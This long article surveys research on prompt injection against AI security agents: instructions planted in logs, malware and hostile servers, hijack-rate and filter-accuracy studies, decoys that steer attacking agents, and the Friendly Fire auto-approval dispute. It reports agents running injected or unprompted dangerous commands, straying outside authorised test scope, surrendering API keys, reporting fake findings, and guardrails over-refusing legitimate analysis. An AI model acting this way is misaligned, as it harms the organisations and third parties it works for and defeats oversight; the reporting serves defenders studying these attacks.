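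As with Gaslight's fake messages, the planted text can help defenders detect the malware, and Talos already collects samples by searching for such text. Cohen advises treating it as evidence regardless of the analyser's verdict. Its weight should depend on where it appears. A request for weapons advice has no innocent purpose in a package for processing genetic data, but a library that tests AI guardrails may contain hundreds of such requests. A rule that blocked every file with forbidden text would produce false alarms on the tools and reports that security teams use.

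Marking the file as data, which Cohen and Fetterman both recommend, probably helps less here than it does against Skynet or Gaslight. A guardrail outside the model may respond to the text's subject regardless of its role. Cohen notes that this layer evaluates the whole input at once, and the forbidden words are still there after the software labels them as data.

### Should guardrails refuse less?

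John Scott-Railton, who investigates spyware at the Citizen Lab, has argued that aggressive refusals create openings for attackers. JFrog's test shows how an attacker who can predict what a guardrail will block can attach that material to anything they want to keep from an AI scanner. The trick works more reliably against stricter and more consistent guardrails. Strict guardrails also wrongly refuse honest users, which Scale Labs describes as a denial of service caused by safety measures. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, argues that defenders therefore need to be able to customise the guardrails on the models they use.

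One reason to keep strict refusals is that a guardrail usually can't identify the user. Cohen, who is otherwise critical of such refusals, thinks cutting off the answer is usually right in a chat window, where the user may be a stranger asking for a guide to live malware. If guardrails allowed forbidden subjects whenever they appeared inside a file, people who wanted help with a weapon would soon learn to put their questions in files. A mistaken refusal is also potentially less harmful than a mistaken answer, because a defender can repeat a scan with another tool, but a provider can't take back instructions that a model has given to the wrong person.

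This reply is strong when the defender has time and other tools. The gap Scott-Railton describes leads to an installed package only if the pipeline treats a missing verdict as approval, and the company can fix that without changing the model. The reply is weaker during a live attack, when an incident responder needs to know within minutes what a script does and a refusal causes a delay even if everyone handles it correctly.

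Providers may not have to choose between the two. The analyses that Cohen saw disappear explained how a package hid its malware, which doesn't help anyone with a weapon. A guardrail that put more weight on the answer than on the subject of the input could allow such analyses and still block real weapons advice. It would have to be accurate, because harmful answers don't always look harmful. Looser hacking rules for professionals probably wouldn't solve this problem alone, because the text in these files is about weapons and would still trigger the weapons guardrails.

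## Commands hidden in logs, and filters that miss them or raise false alarms

Putting text into a company's logs is easier than getting a malware file in front of an analyst's agent, because servers record what visitors send them. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that the attacker chooses the contents of many log fields, including the web address a visitor requests and the username someone tries in a failed login. An injected instruction can therefore arrive in the same request as the attack it covers up, and the defender's logging system stores both.

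### The LogJack experiment

Companies that run their software on cloud servers use agents to find out why something failed, and some let the agent fix it too. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested what these agents do when some of the logs they read contain injected instructions.

Shah placed 42 records in a real Amazon cloud account, including application logs, error reports and the output of automated software builds. Thirty-two contained an injected instruction to run a harmful command, such as one giving an attacker more access or copying data out of the company. The other ten were harmless. The agent had tools to read the records and run commands, but the test software intercepted each command before it took effect and ended the session at the first dangerous one.

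Eight models read each of the 32 attack records five times, which makes 160 trials per model. Shah repeated this with three versions of the agent's standing instructions. In the "active" version, the agent could investigate problems and fix them. The "passive" version told it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the "encouraged" version told it to carry out fixes directly. Shah counted a trial as a hijack only if the agent's first dangerous command matched the injected one exactly. The results for the active version were:

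| Model | Hijack rate | 95% confidence interval | Ran any dangerous command | Reported the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 79.9–91.2% | 99.4% | 0 of 160 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 45.7–61.7% | 88.1% | 10 of 160 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 44.5–60.4% | 62.5% | 15 of 160 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 25.9–41.0% | 41.2% | 14 of 160 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 10.4–22.2% | 57.5% | 16 of 160 |
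| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 7.3–17.9% | 42.5% | 34 of 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 4.9–14.2% | 15.6% | 128 of 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0–2.3% | 19.4% | 115 of 160 |

The differences between the models are far too large to be due to chance, but the intervals are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if all 160 trials were independent. Each model read 32 texts five times, and repeated trials of the same text tend to give the same result. GPT-4o, for example, resisted one blatant instruction in all five trials and obeyed one disguised as a routine repair note in all five. If each text counted only once, Sonnet's result would be 0 hijacks in 32, which is compatible with a true hijack rate of up to about 11%.

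Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from acting on it. Opus reported the attempt more often than Sonnet, yet it ran the injected command in 14 trials. Sonnet never ran an injected command, but in 31 trials it ran a different dangerous command that it had devised while investigating. Shah also saw Gemini identify an instruction as suspicious, remove the plainly malicious part and run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a production system.

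*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found a similar gap with web pages. Across fifteen models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction, it also flagged the text as an attack in a separate detection test. Evidently, many hijacked models can recognise the attack but don't use that ability while working on a task. This is a reason to run detection as a separate step, even if the same model does both jobs.

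All eight models in LogJack are now at least a generation old. The more recent *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models longer command-line tasks and planted injected instructions in files, settings and program output. The average hijack rate was 19.6%, and newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5's rate was 26.3%, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 again had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so this doesn't confirm Shah's result.

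Nguyen and colleagues also took 456 attacks that had succeeded against some of these models and replayed them in the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22%) worked again. A hijack rate therefore depends on the software around a model as well as the model itself, so a team can't tell how safe its own agent is by looking up its model in Shah's table.

### Running commands with no attacker present

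Some models also ran dangerous commands when given LogJack's ten harmless records. These records contained realistic errors, and some were reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs engineers had already made. In the active condition, Llama ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials (44%), Opus in 9 (18%), Devstral in 2, GPT-4o and Gemini in 1 each, and the other three models in none.

A command in an old incident report is a record of what somebody did, but some models treat it as something to do now. An agent that repeats last month's repair may undo a later change or give an account permissions it no longer needs. Shah concludes that an agent that does this is dangerous even when nobody is attacking it.

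Opus ran dangerous commands about as often on the harmless control records (18%) as on records with injected instructions (15.6%). Some of its commands in the attack trials were exact copies of the injected ones, so the attacks clearly had an effect, but Opus would have needed restraints even without an attack. Sonnet ran no dangerous commands on the harmless records, so the injected text probably provoked the 31 it ran in the attack trials.

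The 44% may overstate the problem. Shah used text patterns to identify dangerous commands and did not validate those patterns against human judgement. Since the agent had permission to fix things, an engineer might have approved of some of the flagged commands.

Still, this tendency is particularly awkward for security teams because they work with material full of commands, such as penetration-testing reports and logs of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026.

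When Shah told the agents to report and not to fix anything, no model ran a dangerous command when given a harmless record. Hijack rates fell to 1.9% or less for seven of the models, but Llama still ran the injected command in 30.0% of trials (23.0–37.7%). A strict written policy may therefore be enough for one model but fail badly with another. Removing the tools that run commands works for any model, and an agent that only has to explain a log doesn't need them.

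### Why the filters missed the instructions

Many companies try to catch injected instructions before the agent reads them by putting a filter, usually a small classifier, between the tools and the model. Shah tested such filters on the 32 attack records. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one, the most blatant, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open classifier from ProtectAI also caught one, but raised a false alarm on a harmless record. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail did not inspect the results of tool calls.

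The filters did recognise the same instructions when Shah presented them without the log format. Shah's explanation is that developers train these classifiers on direct, obvious attacks, and that timestamps, service names and error messages make the same text look like normal operations.

A larger study, Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), supports this explanation. Liu compared fifteen filters on several collections of text, with each filter set to flag 1% of the harmless items. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injected instructions in a collection of emails, tables and code answers, but only 2.1% of those in the output of simulated banking, travel and office tools. Its training data included 1,116 items from the first collection, though not the attacks used in the test.

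Liu also tested whether a filter is better at catching attacks that were in its training data. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in the records of a simulated shop, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with a new one. It had apparently learned to recognize attacks in one kind of document, and this did not carry over to another.

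Training filters on the right kind of document does seem to work. The best filter in Liu's study, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on examples of instructions planted in documents and tool output. It caught 82.2% of the attacks in the simulated office tools and all of those in the shop, with almost no false alarms. Shah's April result is therefore not conclusive about input filters. But Liu used fixed attacks from public collections, and an attacker who adapted to a particular filter would do better.

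Cloud logs may also be harder for filters than Liu's tests. Genuine error reports often recommend commands, so an injected repair note can look ordinary. It is an attack because of who wrote it and why, and a filter can't always tell that from the text.

### Checking the command instead

Shah reports, without giving figures, that checking an agent's commands before they ran was partly successful. Dangerous commands have recognisable patterns, and a command that grants administrator rights looks much the same whether an engineer or an attacker suggested it. The check therefore only has to decide whether the agent should be allowed to run the command, not whether a piece of text is an attack. Shah proposes letting agents read freely, asking a person to approve changes, and blocking shell commands and changes to access rights.

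These rules would also have stopped many of the dangerous commands that agents ran on harmless records. No injection filter could have prevented those commands, because the records contained no injection. Security researchers quoted by SC Media, who had turned error logs into attacks on agents, likewise recommend monitoring what an agent is about to do and stopping it before it acts. They also advise never letting a tool's output drive command execution. Taken literally, this would rule out agents that repair systems, since a repair depends on what the logs show, but it is a reasonable rule for agents that only investigate.

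Some security agents need dangerous commands for their work, so simply blocking those commands would stop the work too. Checking commands also can't prevent a wrong verdict, because an agent can leave an attack out of its summary without running a command.

Text injected into logs can easily cause wrong verdicts, at least with older models. Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, classify log entries, summarise them and recommend a response. Averaged over all their attacks and tasks, the injected text succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with the best of three simple defences. Summaries were the most vulnerable, and one type of attack spoiled 96% of them when there was no defence. The model hardly ever called the entry harmless explicitly. It left out or played down the attack recorded in the log, so a program that looked for an explicit "harmless" label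 would have caught almost none of these failures.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found a much higher average attack success rate, 83.4%, across three production models. Combining input filtering, stricter prompts and checks on the models' answers cut successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. The gap between 26.6% and 83.4% is not surprising, because the two studies used different attacks and models. In both studies, some attacks got through every defence.

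### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A more sensitive filter catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Security documents are the hardest to classify because a report about prompt injection may quote an injected instruction word for word, and an incident log has to preserve what the attacker wrote.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) made an early attempt to measure false alarms. They looked for words much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words. The open filters of the time wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences in this test set, called NotInject. ProtectAI's filter flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, apparently because of the word "ignore".

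NotInject is fairly easy for newer guard models. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), they flagged between 0% and about 11% of its harmless sentences, and the highest rate came from sentences with three trigger words. A low rate doesn't show that a filter is good, however, because a filter that never flagged anything would score perfectly.

Filters still raise many false alarms in more realistic tests. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests them on harmless prompts about security, instructions and model behaviour, with 872 taken from public collections and 600 written for the purpose. The best filter that Shire and Kim trained themselves had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), but it flagged 31% of the public prompts and 48% of the purpose-written ones. Four filters and guard models from other developers flagged between 15% and 80%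 of the whole set at their normal settings.

For comparison, Shire and Kim tested a simple filter that matched a list of suspicious phrases. It caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data, yet flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts.

No threshold (the score above which a filter raises an alarm) let any of Shire and Kim's own filters keep an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. The best filter often made mistakes with very high confidence. Training it on more harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the purpose-written prompts but left many on the public ones. Shire and Kim chose difficult prompts, so these rates don't predict how often a filter would raise false alarms in normal use. They are more relevant to a security team, whose usual documents resemble those prompts.

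Filters also raise false alarms on the output of agents' tools. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the share of harmless tool output that filters flagged at their normal settings ranged from 0% to over 90%. PIGuard, a filter designed to avoid false alarms, flagged 29.5% of the output from the simulated office tools, including a message that only confirmed a password change. If every alarm had stopped the agent, PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

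A filter that rarely flags ordinary prose can still raise many false alarms on tool output. One ProtectAI filter flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the office tools' output and 66.9% of the shop's. Filters that did badly on one set of tools also tended to do badly on the other, so a team can learn a lot by running a filter on a sample of its own harmless logs before buying it. The format of the output can also affect the false alarm rate. In one of Liu's tests, removing the field names from the tool output cut PIGuard's rate from 20.0% to 6.7%.

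Large models make better filters, but they still raise false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* found that Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 4.8% of harmless web pages, the lowest rate among the frontier models it tested. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) presents a 5.7% false-alarm rate as acceptable for most applications. Most of those false alarms, however, came from text with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation describing system commands, and security teams read such documents all day.

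Better training examples can reduce false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state while it works. Probes trained in the usual way flagged 92–98% of harmless messages that had the same format as an attack. Adding such messages to the training data, along with copies of the attacked sessions without the attack, cut that rate to 3–16%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. These results are for applications included in the training data. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probes missed more attacks on some models.

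Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that adding a short, innocent-looking piece of text to users' requests could make Llama Guard 3, a guardrail against unsafe content, block over 97% of them. Few attackers could repeat this exactly, because the attacker in the test knew the guardrail's parameters and could alter the user's software. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes another denial-of-service attack, which exhausts a guardrail's computing resources instead of triggering false alarms. Both results are reasons not to let one flag shut down a whole analysis, particularly when outsiders write part of the text.

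### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for an analyst

Because attacks are rare, even a good filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, an agent reads 20,000 log lines in a day, and 10 of them contain injected instructions. A filter that catches 90% of the injected instructions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless lines would raise 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones.

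The filter flags 9 of the 10 real cases and misses one. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 19,990 lines, or about 200. The analyst therefore receives about 209 flags, of which roughly one in 23 is real.

If each flag takes two minutes to check, the analyst needs almost seven hours to check them all. After twenty false alarms in a row, it is hard to give the next flag the same attention, so the analyst may well dismiss some of the nine real cases. Having the software delete every flagged line would save that time but lose about 200 harmless lines. In a security log, many of these would probably be records of ordinary attacks, which the analyst needs most.

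Catching more attacks would hardly change the workload, since a filter that caught all 10 attacks would raise 210 flags. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 29 flags, which the analyst could check in an hour. A rate of 5%, close to that of Opus 5.5 on web pages, would produce about 1,000 false alarms, too many for anyone to check. This is why Liu compares filters at a fixed, low false-alarm rate.

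A second, slower check can clear many of the false alarms. Suppose another model reviews the 209 flags, keeps 90% of the real ones and clears 95% of the false ones. The analyst then gets about 18 flags, of which 8 are real, but the second check wrongly clears one real attack. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same suspicious vocabulary, the second will clear far fewer false alarms. Log lines also repeat, so grouping identical ones before anyone reviews them could shorten the list further without missing anything.

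## Penetration-testing agents that read replies from hostile servers

An agent that tests a company's defences by attacking them needs dangerous commands, unlike an agent that explains logs. Every command it sends to the machine under test brings back a reply, and whoever controls that machine can choose the reply's contents.

The agent scans the target to find out which services are running, picks the one that looks weakest and tries a tool on it. The model uses the reply to choose the next tool, and this continues until the agent gets in or reaches its step limit. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reply both guides the agent's next action and serves as evidence for its final report, so a false reply can spoil both.

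Clients who pay for a test are usually honest, but an intruder may already share control of their servers. Testers who look for flaws in strangers' websites for a reward know even less about who runs those sites. It is safest to assume that any reply may be hostile.

### Authorised scope

A penetration test is legal because the client has agreed to it, and that agreement covers only a written list of systems, called the authorised scope. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) prints the scope given to an agent on a university network. It lists twelve blocks of addresses, containing about 8,000 addresses in all, and provides a login for use only within them. The agent may not access anything else.

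The model processes the list of permitted targets like any other text in its prompt. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) warns that if the scope exists only in the prompt, an agent that follows a redirect to someone else's machine has done something illegal, and the tester learns of it only from the report.

Agents sometimes go outside the authorised scope even when no hostile text has prompted them to. *Beyond Automation* (2026) is an observational study of human testers working with language models. One participant asked the model to check its connection to two authorised subnets (sections of a network), and the model found a third and tested that as well. Another model suggested an out-of-scope network as a possible line of attack, and the participant selected it. The model treated the selection as authorisation and continued even after recognising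 that the network wasn't in the original scope.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency with 30 tasks in which an agent can reach the goal only by leaving the scope. Each task also has a version without scope limits, which measures skill. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than the older Sonnet 4.6 on skill and 35.6 points higher on staying within the scope. The result is encouraging because it shows that a more capable model can also be more obedient, but it compares only two models.

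A firewall that blocks all traffic to addresses outside the test's scope would stop a hostile server from steering the agent into attacking a third party, whichever model the agent uses. It would not protect the tester from the server itself, because the agent has to be able to connect to it.

### The CAI study

CAI (Cybersecurity AI) is an open-source framework for building agents that find and exploit security flaws. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (August 2025) showed in *Cybersecurity AI* how a hostile server could turn such an agent against its user. They set up a web server with injected instructions in its pages and told CAI to examine it. The instructions were meant to make the agent give the server's owner control of the tester's machine, or send over secrets such as API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid service.

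Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each. The agent carried out the injected instruction in 128 of 140 attempts (91.4%). The least successful kind of attack worked in 7 of 10 attempts, and compromise took about 20 seconds on average. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning describe these agents as unprotected, but CAI already had some guardrails, including labels with instructions to treat server replies as data. They suggest that the model treated the labels as a sign that the text was trustworthy, though they did not test this explanation.

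They then added defences in four layers:

- a sandbox for the agent's commands
- a check on web content before the model reads it
- a block on saving certain kinds of dangerous script
- further checks on what goes into the model and what comes out

With these in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded.

This shows only that the defences stop the attacks they were designed for. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested the new rules on the same 14 variants, and Liu's results with other filters suggest that success on familiar examples may not carry over to new ones. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call their own defences fragile, since any new model ability could open a way around them. They don't report how much each layer contributed or which model they used, and they give a false-alarm rate below 0.1% without describing a test.

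Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI. Rynning, who works at Oracle, found and reported the flaw. A company has little to gain from exaggerating a flaw in its own product, so the 91.4% is easier to trust than the perfect score after the repair.

Newer models resist injected instructions much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, even though the attackers could see the whole conversation. However, these were general-purpose agents that had not been told to find and exploit weaknesses.

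In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) ran a more relevant test on eight penetration-testing agents, including CAI. The target website had a decoy page designed to get each agent to hand over its own API key. Each agent ran three times with each of two models.

| Agent | Models | Runs in which the agent gave up its key | Explanation in *AgentTrap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 5 of 6 | The agent took the request for part of an exploit |
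| PentestAgent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 4 of 6 | The agent took the request for part of an exploit |
| Strix | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 0 of 6 | The agent's tools could not reach the key |
| pentest-ai, PentAGI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro | 0 of 12 | None given |
| AIDA, Claude Code, PentestGPT | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 18 | The models recognised the trick and refused |

CAI gave up its key even though its instructions included checking replies for malicious content. *AgentTrap* doesn't state whether the 2025 defences were switched on, so this doesn't prove that they failed. The Claude and DeepSeek models ran in different agents, so the test can't separate the effects of the model and the software around it. But the software clearly matters, since the same two DeepSeek models gave up the key in some agents and not in others. Strix has the more dependable protection, because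 it works even if the decoy fools the model.

### Mantis

In *AgentTrap*, the defender sets a decoy for the attacker's agent. The idea is about as old as penetration-testing agents. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built Mantis, which protects a computer by planting prompt injections for an attacker's agent to read.

Mantis runs decoy services with obvious weaknesses next to the real ones. It sends the planted text only after an agent has broken into a decoy, which is good evidence that the visitor is an attacker. Pasquini and colleagues also found agents easier to steer once they seemed to be making progress. The defender can passively trap the agent in an endless fake file system, which wastes its owner's time and money, or actively make the agent give the defender control of the attacker's machine, which is known as hacking back.

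The tests used three agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three practice machines rated "very easy". The agents broke into the machines in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and in less than 3% of runs with it. Mantis worked as intended in about 95% of runs. The easy machines made defence harder, because an agent that finds the real weakness quickly may never visit the decoy. No agent tried to turn back once it was in the fake file system.

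Mantis and the hostile server in the CAI study exploit the same weakness. An agent can't tell from a reply whether a criminal or a defender wrote it, so either side can exploit the weakness by controlling the text the agent reads. Making agents better at ignoring injected instructions therefore also takes a defence away from companies that criminals attack with agents.

By 2026 this seems to have happened. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 kinds of misleading text, some modelled on Mantis, in 15 vulnerable web applications and had four newer models attack each one. The models succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairs of model and application with the planted text, and in the same number without it. They ignored most of the text, and the rest added one or two steps to their attacks. The test differed from the Mantis experiment in that the text was on the pages from the start,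 rather than appearing only after the agent broke into a decoy.

### False evidence

The same newer models fell for a more elaborate decoy. *AgentSnare* sets up a fake computer and invents consistent files and accounts as the agent explores. The attacking agents succeeded in none of the 60 pairs. Of their 724 claims to have completed the task, 648 relied on evidence from the decoy. False information misled these models even though plain orders had not, as also happened with the malware in *ALIBI*.

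Honest testers are exposed to this too, because their agents can return a wrong report without obeying anyone. Chen and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.5, test a practice web shop with known flaws. In half of the runs, their software altered some of the shop's replies, so that for one flaw a successful attack looked like a failure. The agents properly verified this flaw in 44% of ordinary runs but in none of the runs with altered replies. They took a median of 14 extra actions without finding proof, although another way to confirm the flaw remained open. Verification fell less for two other flaws whose evidence was easier to recover, from 45.3% to 40.0% for one and from 84.0% to 58.7% for the other.

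An intruder who wants to keep access to a company's systems would benefit from this kind of mistake. A long list of failed attempts in a report is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, and a tester should confirm important negative results with a different method.

Agents also report false positives. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested ARTEX, an attack framework that real intruders have used, on websites with planted fake secrets. ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those cases, it did so even though it correctly labelled something else as a decoy in the same report.

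### When an honest tester meets a decoy

Defenders who plant decoys assume that legitimate users never touch them. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports a case in which a legitimate agent already had the correct key for a set of records but used a planted one it came across, and lost its access. This happened in a single run with a very small model. In another run, a somewhat larger model saw the decoy and left it alone. Ghifiardi recommends responding to decoy use in ways that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block in the experiment.

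A penetration tester's agent is far more likely to interact with a decoy, since its job is to look for stolen keys and weak services. A decoy that only raises an alarm does no harm, and the client may want to know whether it works, but one that hacks back could expose the tester's machine, which may hold findings about other clients. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that hacking back raises legal and ethical problems, and ran their experiments only in closed environments.

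Some defences may affect honest testers more than criminals. *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) describes defenders who plant text on forbidden subjects so that an attacker's agent refuses to continue. The makers of Hades used the same trick against scanners. Schneier notes that the trick works only on agents with guardrails. Criminals can avoid it by running an open-weight model without guardrails, but professionals who use a commercial model have to deal with the refusal.

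Some decoys don't use injected instructions. Those in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) ask an intruder for a piece of writing, such as a note explaining a change, before releasing fake credentials. The system identified which of 15 models was behind an attack with about 90% accuracy, using this writing and any name the agent gave for its model. Such a decoy would do little harm to an honest tester's agent.

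Testers can partly prepare their agents for decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) presents a testing agent that looks for signs of deception. According to *Say Shibboleth*, the agent correctly identified 97% of open-source decoys when its prompt listed their telltale signs, and 19% without the list. *AgentSnare*, whose decoys have no fixed signs, still supplied the evidence for 78% of the agent's claims of success. More simply, testers can agree with the client beforehand on which decoys the agent might meet, though this spoils any test of whether the client's staff would notice an attack.

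### Capture-the-flag exercises

The Mantis decoys imitate weak services common in capture-the-flag competitions, because much of models' hacking knowledge comes from published competition material. Developers also use this material deliberately. *AgentSnare* mentions Cyber-Zero, a system that turns public write-ups into simulated sessions for training attack agents. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) instead lets an agent look up competition knowledge while it works, which raised the number of challenges it solved from 39 to 73 out of 100.

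The exercises are popular as tests because a program can check whether the agent found the flag. *Capture the Flags* (2026) names Intercode and Cybench as two widely used collections. But published solutions may end up in a model's training data, so a high score can partly reflect memorization. *Capture the Flags* addresses this kind of problem by testing agents on families of altered challenges that work the same way as the originals.

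Agents have also changed capture-the-flag competitions. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that almost half of the players at the 2025 BSides San Francisco event seemed to have ChatGPT open, but it could solve only the easy challenges. It says "everything changed" by early 2026.

Some organisers have responded by planting text for the agents. Apvrille and Cauquil report in *Chain of Thought F\*\*\*s everybody* that Ph0wn, a competition held in March 2026, tried injected instructions, false leads and fake flags, and that the result "wasn't perfect". That same month, Insomni'hack added a file meant to disrupt coding agents. Another organiser considered injected instructions but decided against them, writing in *ritsec 2026* that they "might have worked once upon a time".

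These accounts are useful, but they are not controlled trials, and little published work measures hijack rates in real competitions. Mantis measured them on competition-style machines, but with models from 2024. None of these tests shows how an agent reacts to an injected instruction in a write-up. A write-up may be a harder case than a server because the agent opens it expecting to follow its advice.

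Even a good exercise leaves out much of what makes live work risky. Its designers plant a flaw for the agent to find, and normally nobody is harmed if the agent breaks something. Odd text on a competition server is often a clue from the organisers, so an agent trained on these exercises may learn to pursue text it should distrust elsewhere. Scope is also simpler because the target exists to be attacked, which is one reason criminals present real targets as competition exercises.

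*ritsec 2026* describes language models that could not solve a challenge and guessed a plausible flag, which players submitted without checking. The organisers knew the right answers and used them to disqualify most of the offending teams. A live penetration test has no answer key, so a client who receives an invented finding has to send someone to check it.

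## Reviewing unknown code with an agent: the Friendly Fire dispute

A penetration tester's agent has to run commands, but an agent that reviews a stranger's code could often just read it. Developers tend to use a general coding agent for this, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which can also run commands on the developer's machine. In the summer of 2026, people publicly disputed whether an agent should be able to run commands while it reviews strangers' code.

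On 8 July the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, reported that coding agents had run a program planted in outside code they were asked to review for security. Its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, called the attack Friendly Fire. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, it worked against Claude Code with three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex with GPT-5.5. All the agents were in modes where software, not a person, approves commands. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* says the same material worked on all four models without changes. AI Now gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the hijack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

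Neither company had replied to ITPro by the time it published its article. A month later, Anthropic released a long defence of automatic approval that doesn't mention Friendly Fire, so the two sides have mostly not responded to each other's arguments.

### What AI Now recommends

AI Now's first recommendation is to keep agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It argues that models' architecture prevents them from distinguishing untrusted data from safe instructions, so nobody can fix the flaw within the model itself. Deployers can give an agent less autonomy, but AI Now expects them to struggle to remove the problem completely.

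AI Now starts from the same premise as David C at the NCSC but draws a stronger conclusion. David C would rule out language models only where the remaining risk is intolerable, whereas AI Now in effect judges it intolerable across a whole field. To support that judgment, AI Now would have to compare agents with the alternative, which is often an analyst with too little time or a package that nobody reviews, and it doesn't. It also tested ordinary installations, so its claim that commonly deployed mitigations will fail is well supported for those products but much less so for an agent on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing.

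AI Now's second recommendation applies to any agent that takes in untrusted data, whatever its purpose. It advises against using one if any of these conditions holds:

- the agent can run arbitrary code
- it has access to a security-critical environment, which includes the machine it runs on
- an automated pipeline processes its output without sanitising it
- people use its output to make security or safety decisions

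Friendly Fire is good evidence for the first two conditions. The fourth goes much further and would rule out nearly all the triage described so far, because a verdict on a package is a security decision even if the agent only reads files. *ALIBI* provides some evidence for it by showing that a false account of a file could reverse most of a model's verdicts, even with no command involved. But a single rule for verdicts and execution seems too broad, because a team can check a verdict by other means before acting on it, whereas a planted program does its harm as soon as it runs.

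In its third recommendation, AI Now rejects the compromise of having a person approve each command. It warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestions, and of fatigue from constant prompts. If developers under time pressure approve every prompt, the agent can in practice run anything, and the approval step only makes the setup look safer.

### Why the makers let a classifier approve commands

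Anthropic and OpenAI also think people are poor at approving commands, and cite this as a reason to automate the decision. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. How often users bypassed the prompts is more telling. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands through automatically.

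OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. They argue that frequent prompts make people less safe by driving them to remove the restrictions altogether.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers published in November, found that even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approvals without close review than the rest did, for six of the seven types of action. AI Now worries most about these developers. The answers are self-reported,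 but people rarely overstate how careless they are.

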